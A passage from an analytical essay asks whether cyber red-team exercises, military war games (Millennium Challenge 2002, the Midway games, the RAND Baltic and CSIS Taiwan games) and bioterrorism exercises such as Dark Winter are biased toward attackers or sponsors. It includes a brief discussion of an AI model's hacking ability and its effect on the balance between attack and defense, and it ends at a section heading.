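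In 2011, Whetstone's *Information Assurance Assessments for Fielded Systems During Combatant Command Exercises* had already described ground rules that kept cyber disruption out of exercises and hid its effects. Red teams concentrated on gathering intelligence, partly because the rules restricted what else they could do. Anyone who took their behavior as a forecast might wrongly conclude that real attackers prefer spying to sabotage.

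About a decade before the fiscal 2022 review, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the services to include realistic cyber conditions in all major exercises. DOT&E found that by then most exercises allowed some kind of cyber adversary, but usually one much less capable than an advanced adversary. Realistic effects were still rare, and the office had little data on whether troops could carry out their missions under a serious cyberattack.

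In fiscal 2023, DOT&E praised several commands for making their exercises more like rehearsals for real operations. But it reported that in fiscal 2024 organizers still refused unrestricted red-team activity more often than not. In fiscal 2025, it found commanders still cautious, though willing to allow controlled, low-impact effects.

Organizers have a reasonable motive for restricting the red team. An exercise may bring together thousands of people to practice moving troops or defending against missiles, and a red team that shut down the headquarters on the first morning would waste most of that effort. But the restriction can lead two people to opposite conclusions about the same exercise. A tester who sees the red team take control of a network may conclude that the attackers won, while the commander, whose staff never lost the use of that network, may conclude that cyberattacks hardly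 mattered.

Time limits also usually help the defender. DOT&E contrasts tests lasting one or two weeks with longer operations in which red teams can search quietly for weaknesses. If a team has a 5% chance of finding a way in each week, it has a 10% chance of getting in within two weeks and a 93% chance within a year. The real difference would be smaller, because a longer operation also gives defenders more time to notice the intruders. Even the longer operations of fiscal 2021 were "part-time" because there weren't enough people to run them.

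The red teams have some advantages over real attackers, since they work for the same military as the defenders and may understand its networks better than a foreign service would, and sometimes the organizers let them in. But they have less time, fewer tools and less freedom than the attackers they imitate, so if they can break in, a well-funded foreign service probably could too. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the network is safe, because one of the restrictions may have caused the failure.

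### The Digital Pearl Harbor game

A 2002 war game had the opposite bias because its rules were generous to the attackers. The US Naval War College and the research firm Gartner wanted to know whether terrorists could use computers to cripple the American economy. Harrington (2003), in *Experts*, reported that the game involved 100 experts from industry and government, 20 of whom played a terrorist cell with $200 million and five years to prepare. Separate groups planned attacks on telephones, the internet, electric power and finance.

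The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002) reports that the attackers could also draw on the kind of intelligence governments collect. Panels of experts vetted the techniques, which came from real life. The press accounts describe the attackers' plans in detail but mention no blue team trying to stop them.

The organizers concluded that an attack was possible. Craig Koerner, a professor at the college, called the scenario "too plausible for comfort," according to Route Fifty's *War college calls a digital Pearl Harbor doable* (2002). IT World Canada's *Cyber-threat more than just a game* reported that Gartner's French Caldwell later presented the game in Sydney as proof that a cyberattack was feasible and that financial services were the easiest target.

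But the attackers couldn't do everything. Jackson (2002) reports in *A digital Pearl Harbor might not be so easy* that the group studying electric power didn't think it had the resources to attack the whole US grid. Gartner's Richard Hunter told Harrington that bringing down the telephone network was probably beyond most terrorist organizations. The Register reported that Koerner considered lasting damage across the country virtually impossible.

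The attackers therefore won if winning meant causing a serious disruption somewhere, but not if it meant crippling the country. This is why a digital Pearl Harbor could be "doable" in one headline while Harrington wrote that the attackers "didn't do well."

The game also assumed that a large conspiracy could stay secret for five years. The Register's reporter doubted this, since the attackers would have to recruit insiders, and one of the team leaders made a similar point. If the plot had a 20% chance of being exposed each year, it would have only a 33% chance of staying secret for all five. An estimate of the real risk would have to include the chance of exposure and the chance that anyone with $200 million would try.

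Nearly every assumption favored the attackers, so the limits they ran into are more informative than their successes. Experts with a large hypothetical budget and no opponents still couldn't find a way to do lasting nationwide damage. But they had only three days to look, and their conclusions apply to the networks of 2002.

### Predictions and events

Fears of a digital Pearl Harbor didn't depend on this game. In 1998, a critic had already complained in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that such attacks remained hypothetical. UPI's *Cyber-experts Worry About Attack* (2005) reported a survey in which 45% of corporate security chiefs expected an attack that would plunge the United States into chaos. About 13% expected it within a year, but it didn't happen.

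James Lewis, a former US technology official, made a similar point at a conference that OODA Loop covered. He said there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since he first heard the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995, but no cyberterrorism that made big headlines. This is good evidence that such cyberterrorism was rare, but weaker evidence that it was difficult, because terrorists may have preferred bombs and never tried it.

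Russia's war against Ukraine is a better comparison, because a capable state had strong reasons to launch cyberattacks. As the invasion began in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Western governments blamed Russia. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the security company ESET reported that they had stopped an attempt to cut power by hacking electrical substations. The security company Mandiant later reported that Russian hackers caused a power cut that October, around the same time as missile strikes. In December 2023, an attack interrupted service at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for days.

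Hackers sometimes seriously disrupted Ukraine, but the country kept functioning, and missiles and drones did far more lasting damage to the power grid. This is roughly what the players in 2002 expected for a different country and attacker. Ukraine had unusual advantages, including years of experience with Russian cyberattacks and help from foreign companies, so a less prepared country might have done worse. We also can't calculate a success rate from these cases, because the public record doesn't include every failed attempt.

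NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia runs a large live exercise called Locked Shields, in which teams of defenders protect similar imaginary networks from a red team. The best-known result is a ranking of the defenders, which Finland's team topped in 2022. But the top team could have stopped 90% of the attacks or only 30%. Measuring the balance between attack and defense would require knowing how many attacks each team faced and how many succeeded.

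### Is attack really easier?

The main alternative explanation is that attackers have a real advantage. The usual argument is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. The Pentagon's results partly support this, since red teams succeed despite restrictive rules, but the results also show that the defender's skill can change the outcome.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, argues that it makes little sense to ask whether cyberspace as a whole favors attackers, because the answer depends on who is attacking whom and why. She defines the balance by comparing the value of an operation, minus its cost, for each side. The cost depends mainly on how well an organization can manage complicated technology.

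On this view, attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers have simpler goals. Copying a file is usually easier than making a machine break in a particular way. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Slayton concludes that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders.

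DOT&E's fiscal 2018 finding that successful defenses shared a knowledgeable operator with adequate tools fits this argument well. The Digital Pearl Harbor game fits it too, because the attackers had a good chance of causing a limited disruption but a poor chance of causing a national collapse.

ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* describes a 2025 study in which experts estimated that good security habits make an organization 50% to 80% less likely to suffer from a widespread malware attack. If a careless organization had a 40% chance of suffering from such an attack, a careful one would have an 8% to 20% chance. These are expert judgments, not measured results, but they imply that the outcome of an exercise could change considerably depending on whether its designers assume careful or careless defenders.

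Slayton's argument has limits. Even if defenders are skilled on average, the weakest may not be protected, because attackers can choose their target. High costs may not deter attackers either, since Slayton estimates that each side in the Stuxnet conflict saw benefits far greater than the costs.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, the increase can favor attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws. When neither side searches much, the attacker finds few flaws. As both search more, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to use.

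In a simplified version of the argument, a program has ten flaws, the attacker and the defender each have a chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and the defender immediately repairs whatever it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
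|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The result assumes that the supply of flaws is fixed and that repairs are prompt. If programmers keep adding flaws, or users take months to install repairs, the defender may never reach the bottom of the table. But if the model is roughly right, an exercise's estimate of the attacker's advantage could be accurate one year and badly wrong a few years later.

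### AI and the search for flaws

AI could move both sides quickly along this curve. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software first.

The simplified model shows why early access to a tool could matter. Suppose the tool raises the chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 90%. If both sides have it, the attacker gets in 61% of the time, the same as when neither does. If only the defender has it, the attacker's chance falls to 10%, and if only the attacker has it, the attack almost always succeeds. But if only the defender has it and repairs just half of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance is 43%. The value of early access therefore depends heavily on how fast people repair their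 software.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

This difference matters because finding a flaw helps both sides, while turning a known flaw into a working attack mostly helps the attacker. Defenders can use a working attack to decide which repairs are urgent, but they still have to make the repairs. A model that was much better at exploiting flaws and only slightly better at finding them could help attackers more than defenders wherever repairs are slow. However, Epoch AI's review is about the model's abilities, and testing those without active defenders doesn't show how often real attacks would succeed.

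### A comparison that would separate the explanations

To separate the effect of the rules from the real difficulty of attack, researchers would have to change the rules while keeping the attackers and networks similar. For example, they could randomly assign military networks to tests that differ in whether the red team starts inside or outside the network and whether it has two weeks or six months. If the red teams' win rate depended mostly on these conditions, the rules would explain much of their success. If they won about as often under every set of rules, the explanation would have to be the networks, the defenders or the attackers' skill.

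The researchers would also have to vary how well the defenders are trained. If red teams beat poorly trained defenders but not well-trained ones under the same rules, that would support Slayton's view over the claim that attack is always easier. The researchers would then need to compare the results with real attacks on the same networks, including failed ones, to learn which rules were most realistic.

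To reliably distinguish a 60% win rate from a 40% one, such a study would need roughly 100 independent tests under each set of rules, or about 200 in total. DOT&E listed only 16 assessments of mission effects during exercises in fiscal 2025, so at that pace the study would take more than twelve years. But if one set of rules produced a 90% win rate and the other 30%, about ten tests of each might be enough.

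DOT&E has published pieces of this comparison. Its reports contrast short tests with long ones, trained defenders with untrained ones, and breaking in from outside with succeeding once inside. But the office didn't assign these conditions at random, and commands that welcome a long, realistic test may be those most confident in their defenses. The public summaries also give no win rates for these conditions. The classified reports might contain enough detail for a rougher version of the study, if someone recorded for each test where the red team started, how long it had, what the commander forbade and whether it reached its goal.

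## Do military war games favor the side that attacks?

The well-documented military war games don't consistently favor the attacker. Where organizers are known to have changed a result, they helped the sponsor's side, whether it was attacking or defending. In these games, blue is the sponsor's country or its allies and red is the adversary, so either can be the attacker.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

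Millennium Challenge tested whether American forces could win a war quickly by using better information and closer coordination than their enemy. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it with more than 13,500 troops, combining computer simulations with live exercises at 25 locations. Millennium Challenge cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents.

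Red represented a rogue commander in a Persian Gulf country in 2007. War on the Rocks reports that red had 90 people and blue had 350. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead red, partly because Kernan considered him "devious."

Blue planned to land troops on red's territory, so it was the attacker overall, but red struck first. Van Riper explained why in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly released in 2024. Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired on July 27 and had not responded to two attempts to open talks. Early that morning it moved a second group of amphibious ships into the Gulf. Van Riper concluded that an invasion was coming whatever red did.

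Red then attacked the fleet with missiles and aircraft. Its commanders had stayed off the radio as much as possible, because blue could intercept their messages. They sent their most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights to direct aircraft on the runway. Red had rehearsed the attack the day before with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and blue hadn't reacted. *The Art of War(games)*, a master's paper at the University of Minnesota (Breeze, 2025), reports that the strike sank 19 ships in ten minutes, including an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard.

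The control team ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, it based this number on how many ships blue needed to continue the exercise. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post about the dispute, quotes General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defending the decision to refloat the fleet. He said that blue would otherwise have spent the next 13 days doing nothing. This is a good reason to restart a training exercise, but it meant that both sides played the rest of the war as if red's first strike had mostly failed.

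The organizers also restricted what red could do next. Red was already barred from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because blue didn't have enough staff to play around the clock. On July 29 the organizers changed the rules so that blue could start a ground fight at night but red could not. That day, the exercise director also began sending orders to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to switch on its air-defense radars so that blue could find and destroy them. If blue failed to destroy them, the organizers planned to switch off the remaining defenses.

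Red also wanted to use chemical weapons if blue invaded the mainland, but the director refused. On August 5 blue found it couldn't gather enough force to capture four islands, so the organizers had red's troops surrender on two of them. Blue had been searching for red's commander since August 1 without success. The organizers scripted his location each day until blue killed him, as planned, on August 9. Even with this help, blue had not taken the southern mainland from red when the fighting ended.

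In a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan gave practical reasons for the restrictions. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited for the air to clear or landed elsewhere, but the exercise had no time to wait and no other training areas to use. Kernan denied that the command had decided the outcome in advance. He said that only two of its four main concepts were ready to go forward, which counts against the idea that the command approved everything it had set out to test.

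Anderson and Dilegge are less charitable. Anderson was on the red team and Dilegge supported a related group, so they aren't neutral, but their main complaint is that the people who had developed the concepts supervised the control team and both sets of players, and then ran the analysis. The same people had also ignored the results of a rehearsal in which Van Riper led red.

The organizers helped blue both because they needed to keep thousands of troops on schedule and because they wanted the concepts to succeed. They gave most of this help after blue had begun attacking, so the restrictions helped the attacker by weakening the defender.

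### Did the opening strike exploit the simulation?

Kernan's main explanation for the loss of the fleet was a mistake in the simulation. Real ships in the live exercise had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. The software moved the simulated ships to match, so a fleet that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon suddenly appeared just off the enemy's shore at about the time red attacked.

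A second problem involved the ships' defenses. The software had been written for battles on the open sea, so when the organizers turned it on near busy shipping lanes and air routes, the simulated ships fired at civilian traffic. The organizers therefore switched some of the defenses off, which could have let many more missiles through. For example, if defenses stop 80% of a salvo of 100 missiles, 20 get through, but with the defenses off all 100 do. Kernan thought switching them off might explain the losses to cruise missiles but said he hadn't yet examined this.

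Van Riper acknowledged a related fault, that Blue's missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience recalculated the losses without hits from air-launched missiles and found that only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. The recalculation addresses only part of Kernan's explanation, because it still included hits from missiles launched from land or sea, and Van Riper's account of it doesn't mention the fleet's position.

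A warning may also have failed to reach blue's naval staff. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's work on new concepts, said that blue's commander knew about the planned strike but the naval staff did not, because of an anomaly in the simulation. Cash still asked why the staff hadn't anticipated red's tactics.

Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a skeptical post on a blog about warships, describes three competing accounts of the strike and finds no way to choose between them. The blogger favors the view that red took advantage of the exercise's artificial conditions, but notes that the 752-page official report doesn't give the simulation faults as the cause. In the harshest account, the naval analyst Stuart Slade claims that Van Riper cheated by producing forces from nowhere. According to Van Riper's report, however, red had to justify each capability in detail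 before play began.

Some errors favored blue. Blue shot down ballistic missiles with interceptors that didn't exist yet, and fired 67 more of them than the Navy would have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early. The organizers also stopped red from laying mines or attacking blue's ships on their way to the Gulf, so the whole fleet arrived intact.

The game had large errors in both directions, so the number of ships sunk is weak evidence about how a real strike would go. The game is better evidence that American staff could miss an attack organized without much radio traffic. Because the ships' defenses may have been switched off, the strike can't establish the broader conclusion that some officials drew. The newspaper Dawn reported their view that the exercise had reminded troops that a wily enemy with little to lose keeps "the historic advantage of the attacker."

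Organizers still have to stop their software from shaping the game. In 2026 the US Naval War College ran Global 21, the largest war game in its history, for the commander of the Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Simulations helped to decide which ships each side could find and track, and umpires could step in while the simulations ran. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk warn in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that designers may start to arrange turns around how long a model takes to run. The training lanes in the 2002 live exercise had a similar effect, because they determined where the simulated fleet fought.

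### The games before Midway

In an older story, an attacking fleet also got a sunken ship back. In May 1942 the Japanese navy gamed its coming attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, described the games in a book published after the war. American planes based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was directing the games, cut the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* then reappeared in a game about the next operation. In the real battle a few weeks later, Japan lost both ships and two other carriers.

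The story is plausible but not certain. Okumiya was describing his own ruling, which makes the story more credible. But the book came out years after a disastrous defeat, when surviving officers had reason to blame their superiors. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed that Fuchida's account of the battle itself was wrong on important points. The exact numbers of hits therefore deserve less confidence than the general claim that Ugaki overruled an umpire.

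Ugaki's ruling may have been more realistic than the one it replaced. In the actual battle, the planes based on Midway didn't hit a single Japanese carrier, and dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. An organizer can favor the sponsor's side for a bad reason and still move a particular result closer to the truth. The greater error was to treat the attack as safe when planes from American carriers could still destroy the Japanese carriers.

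### When the home side keeps winning

Each of the US armed services runs large games about future wars. Haffa and Patton (2001), who had taken part in these games as blue players, red players and neutral assessors, wrote in *Wargames* that blue generally wins, although sometimes only narrowly. They based this on personal observation rather than a count of wins and losses.

They describe several ways a sponsor can influence the result without ordering anyone to cheat. One is the choice of forces. Each service plays with the equipment it hopes to own, while often assuming that the other services have advanced less. Players may also assume that reinforcements will arrive promptly and keep coming. If those assumptions are too optimistic, blue gets an advantage before the first move.

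The choice of scenario can also favor one side. The Navy and the Marine Corps were eager to play games in which American forces couldn't use bases on land, because those games show the value of ships. The Army and the Air Force were much less interested. Haffa and Patton summarize the general reaction after such games as "If we don't have access, we won't go." An enemy whose best strategy is to deny American forces the use of bases will do badly if the games seldom allow that strategy.

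Umpires can also give one side a smaller advantage. In one Air Force game, the people running the computer models fell behind, partly because the players had made unexpected choices, and the lead assessor had to "make stuff up," as Haffa and Patton put it. The assessors used earlier computer runs to produce a reasonable but "somewhat favorable" estimate of blue's losses from a massive cruise missile attack on its bases, so the estimate helped the side under attack. Haffa and Patton believe that some controllers push toward a desired outcome without realizing it.

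Small adjustments like these compound over a campaign. If optimistic assumptions raise blue's chance of winning each of four stages from 70% to 85%, its chance of winning all four rises from 24% to 52%.

Sponsors can also resist an unwelcome game. The Army once set its games 20 years in the future to separate them from arguments about the current budget, and used them to explore much smaller and faster units. Senior leaders opposed these ideas, which were well ahead of Army doctrine, and the organizers moved the setting to 10 to 15 years out.

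### The Baltic games

In some games the defending side loses badly. Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, the research organization RAND ran a series of games about a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia. Shlapak and Johnson reported in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* that Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours in every game played with NATO's existing forces. RAND analysts and members of the US armed forces played both sides.

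The game used a map divided into hexagons 10 km across. Rules and tables determined how far units moved and how much damage they did, so an umpire had less room to favor one side than in Millennium Challenge. The organizers kept adjusting the rules as they replayed the game, though they say its basic structure held up.

Most of the result came from the starting forces. Russia attacked with about 27 battalions, all with armored or motorized vehicles. NATO had about a week of warning, which was enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up heavy armor. It had 12 ground combat battalions in the area, seven of which were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units, and no main battle tanks in the field. NATO aircraft destroyed many Russian vehicles but didn't have enough time to stop the advance.

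Some assumptions helped the attacker, such as Polish troops staying home to defend Poland. Others helped the defender. For example, NATO aircraft could use bases in Sweden, which wasn't yet a member. Shlapak and Johnson judged that these bases made little difference to the result.

The repeated runs showed that the result didn't depend on one clever Russian player or one bad NATO plan. But the starting forces stayed much the same across runs, so repetition couldn't show that they were right. If the assumed week of warning was too short, every run had the same error.

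RAND also played games with a stronger NATO force and found that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armored, could prevent a quick defeat if they were in place with enough artillery and air support when the war began. Adding tanks wasn't enough without artillery and air defense. In one game, Russian artillery overwhelmed part of an American armored brigade, and in another, massed air attacks broke up a NATO counterattack. This comparison between forces is probably more reliable than the estimate of 36 to 60 hours, because games are better at ranking plans than at forecasting.

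Kofman (2016), who made the most detailed criticism of the games in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East*, accepted that NATO would lose such a short war and wrote that this was no surprise. But he thought the games made the Russian force too small, because Russia would expect a war with all of NATO and would probably send a force several times larger. He noted that the force in the game was just big enough to conquer the Baltic states and just small enough for a few American brigades to deter. If Kofman is right, the games understated the attacker's strength and overstated how well the proposed remedy would work.

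Kofman also objected that the games left out the Baltic Sea, where Russia could block NATO's ships. They didn't include nuclear weapons, so a successful NATO defense carried no risk of a nuclear response. They also assumed Russia would rush to the capitals, when it might prefer to cut the land route from Poland or seize a small piece of territory and dare NATO to respond. These objections are mostly about whether the organizers simulated the right kind of war. They couldn't have learned how likely an invasion was from games that began with one.

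RAND's team replied in *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) that it had heard most of these arguments from Pentagon audiences for two years, and that they reflected what the defense establishment had believed before the games. A passage quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming the Defense of the Baltics* (2016) describes the games as a way to explore and refine ideas about how each side might fight. RAND's team also argued that a threat to punish Russia after an invasion might fail because Russian leaders could doubt that NATO would carry it out.

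A game's result also depends on how it defines success. In February 2022 Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv within days, but they withdrew after about five weeks without capturing the city. A game that stopped when they reached the outskirts would have recorded a Russian victory. Estonia and Latvia are much smaller than Ukraine and had far fewer troops, so their capitals might well have fallen. But Shlapak and Johnson didn't claim that Russia would win a long war. They wanted NATO to survive the first days because they expected its greater wealth to give it the advantage later.

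Regnier, who studied the games, reports that they are said to have shaped NATO's decision to send more troops to the region. A defeat for blue was useful to anyone who wanted a stronger force there, but that doesn't make it artificial. The difference in available forces was real, and even a harsh critic agreed about the likely winner.

### The Taiwan games and what such games leave out

In a set of games about Taiwan, by contrast, the attacker usually failed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, played out a Chinese invasion 24 times under varying assumptions and published the results in January 2023 as *The First Battle of the Next War*. The United States and its allies still lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

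The defenders' success depended on Taiwan resisting and on American forces joining the fighting quickly and directly, operating from bases in Japan, and having enough long-range anti-ship missiles. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. CSIS relied on fixed rules and tables, as RAND did, but in the CSIS games the attacker usually lost. One reason is that an army crossing a sea is much easier to stop than one driving along a highway.

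The share of the 24 runs that China won depends on how often the organizers chose to use each assumption, so it isn't the probability that a real invasion would succeed. For example, an invader might win 10% of the runs in which an ally helps the defender and every run in which no ally does. It would then win 25% of 24 runs if an ally helped in 20 of them, but 55% if an ally helped in 12.

Breeze argues that public games about a war between the United States and China neglect supplies, the rapid use of weapons, and the possibility of a long war. Breeze found no public game that simulated more than 30 days. Each of these omissions could help either side.

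Leaving supplies out of a war game helps whichever side would have more trouble delivering them. American forces have to bring fuel and ammunition across the Pacific to bases within range of Chinese missiles, so ignoring this helps the defenders. But Chinese troops who land on Taiwan need food, fuel and ammunition from ships that are under attack, so a game that lets them keep fighting without those ships helps the attacker. In the first weeks of an invasion, leaving out supplies may help the attacker more than the defenders.

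Unlimited ammunition mostly helps the side whose plan depends on a scarce weapon. Suppose an invasion fleet has 150 ships, and the defenders can sink ten a day by firing 40 missiles. With unlimited missiles, they destroy the fleet in 15 days. With only 400, they run out after ten days with 50 ships afloat, and the invasion might succeed. The CSIS games did count missiles, and the United States used up its best long-range anti-ship missiles in about a week. Breeze's criticism therefore doesn't apply equally to every game.

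A short game helps the side that is ahead when play stops. In the Baltic games that was the attacker, because NATO's stronger forces had not arrived. In a Taiwan game it may be the defender. If play ends after three weeks with the invaders trapped near the beaches, the organizers will probably score the invasion as a failure. In a longer war China might try again or blockade the island, while the United States might struggle to replace lost ships. But China would also be fighting with damaged trade and a depleted fleet, so it isn't obvious which side a longer game would favor.

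### Attacker or sponsor?

The cases can be compared by who attacked, who ran the game, and who or what decided the results.

| Game | Attacker | Organizer | What decided the results | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway games, 1942 | Japan | Japanese navy | Umpires, overruled by an admiral | Japan |
| US service games, around 2000 | Varied | Each armed service | Assessors using computer models | Usually blue |
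| Millennium Challenge, opening strike | Red | Joint Forces Command | Computer simulation | Red |
| Millennium Challenge, later play | Blue | Joint Forces Command | Control team and exercise director | Blue, although red kept its mainland |
| Baltic games, 2014–2015 | Russia | RAND | Rules and combat tables | Russia |
| Taiwan games, published 2023 | China | CSIS | Rules and combat tables | Usually the defenders |

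Attackers won most of these games, but people remember the games because something dramatic happened, so they aren't a fair sample. How organizers responded to inconvenient results is more useful evidence. In Millennium Challenge, and reportedly in the Midway games, they restored ships to their own side, which was planning an invasion. In the Air Force game, they went easy on their own side while it was under attack.

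Organizers sometimes let an inconvenient result stand. In April 1914 the Russian army gamed its plan to invade East Prussia. According to Breeze, the officers playing Germany held off one Russian army with a small force and destroyed the other, so the attacker lost even though it was the sponsor's own side. After the game, the commanders ignored the result because of the sponsor's preferences. In August the army used what seems to have been the same plan, and the Germans defeated it in much the same way at Tannenberg.

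The claim that the sponsor's purpose decides the outcome can be made to fit any result. If blue wins, a critic can say the sponsor wanted to look strong, and if blue loses, that the sponsor wanted a bigger budget. The claim is testable only if someone records before play begins what the sponsor hopes to show, then checks whether the organizers' changes push the result that way. The changes in Millennium Challenge largely pass this test, because the command had said in advance which concepts it was assessing and the changes let blue keep using them. There is no comparable evidence that anyone altered the Baltic games to make NATO lose.

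War games were therefore biased more toward results that served the sponsor's purpose than toward the attacker, at least when people could overrule the results. When fixed rules decided the results, the winner depended mainly on the forces, geography and warning time that the organizers assumed. Those assumptions can also reflect a sponsor's purpose, but a reader can check them against the real forces and the map.

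## How far do pandemic and bioterrorism exercises assume the outcome?

Bioterrorism exercises usually begin after someone has released the germ, so the organizers have already assumed that the attack worked. The organizers also choose how fast the disease spreads, which largely determines how many people die. Exercises about natural pandemics have no attacker, but they also tend to begin with a germ that is already spreading. Compared with COVID-19, some of these pandemic exercises overstated the deaths and others understated them.

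### What happens before play starts

In May 2000, officials and hospital staff in Denver took part in Operation Topoff, a bioterrorism exercise. The players learned that someone had secretly released plague three days earlier, causing more than 2,000 cases (Hoffman and Norton, 2000, *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise*). Nobody played the people who made the weapon, so the exercise did not test whether they could have failed to make it.

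Other organizers also start their exercises from an assumed event. *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* lists 17 exercises by the event that begins each scenario, such as an outbreak of smallpox, a deliberate release of plague or the return of SARS. The reports on these exercises, together with two on the 2009 influenza pandemic, contain 357 recommendations. Like CISA's exercises, these were meant to improve the response rather than to make a forecast.

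An exercise that begins after a germ has been released sets the attacker's chance of success to 100%, whoever the attacker is. To cause an epidemic, an attacker has to obtain a dangerous germ, produce enough of it and spread it effectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist group would manage these steps 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so its whole plan would work 0.6% of the time. For a government with a large weapons program, the figures might be 100%, 80% and 70%, or 56% overall.

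The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed at these steps despite having hundreds of millions of dollars, scientifically trained members and its own laboratories. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. The New York Times later counted at least nine attempted biological attacks, and investigators haven't linked any illness to them. In the best-documented attempt, in 1993, the cult spread a harmless strain of anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995.

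Nine failures in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%. The cult also repeated some of its mistakes, so its attempts count as fewer than nine independent trials.

Other attackers had more success. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon used a common germ to give 751 people food poisoning, though nobody died. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory had sent them. The real success rate therefore depends heavily on who the attackers are and what they use. This is also why trials of AI uplift in biology concentrate on the steps that exercises skip.

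### Dark Winter

Dark Winter, the best-known bioterrorism exercise, took place at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on June 22 and 23, 2001. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) reports that the 12 participants were all current or former senior government or military officials. They played the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself.

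*Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) is the script for an exercise in which a council meets three times over two weeks of a fictional smallpox epidemic. It describes the situation at each meeting.

| Fictional date | Smallpox cases | Deaths | Vaccine doses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2002 | 20 confirmed | None reported | 12 million |
| December 15 | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million |
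| December 22 | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | None |

At the last meeting the players saw a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February. The briefing notes called these numbers "highly speculative," and Duffy (2003), a magazine account of the exercise, describes them as a worst case the council had asked for.

O'Toole and colleagues, who include two of the exercise's main designers, write that the organizers worked the players' decisions into the story as far as possible. But the players had little influence over the early case counts. The attack happened around December 1, and the vaccine helps only if people receive it within a few days of exposure. By the first meeting it was too late to protect anyone infected in the attack itself, so cases would have risen from 20 to 2,000 whatever the council did.

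The vaccine also ran out largely between meetings. Duffy reports that the council chose to vaccinate only people near known cases, which would have left 8.9 million doses according to the briefing. In the script, political pressure then led officials to send a million doses to each of three states and half a million to each of 12 others. That used up nine million of the 12 million doses in a few days. Frightened governors might well have forced the same change in a real outbreak, but the shortage that dominated the second meeting came mainly from this scripted change.

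The organizers gave the players conflicting information about the attackers. In the opening briefing, O'Toole, playing a deputy health secretary, told them that someone who already had the virus would face no major technical problems. Six days later in the story, two of them received a memo saying that making such a weapon was far beyond any known terrorist group and that a government was probably involved. Two years before the exercise, O'Toole (1999) had written in *Smallpox* that only a terrorist backed by a rogue state could obtain and use the virus. If that is right, the scenario's probability depends on how likely a state is to give terrorists smallpox or use it directly, and none of the players' decisions were relevant to that.

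### The dispute over the transmission rate

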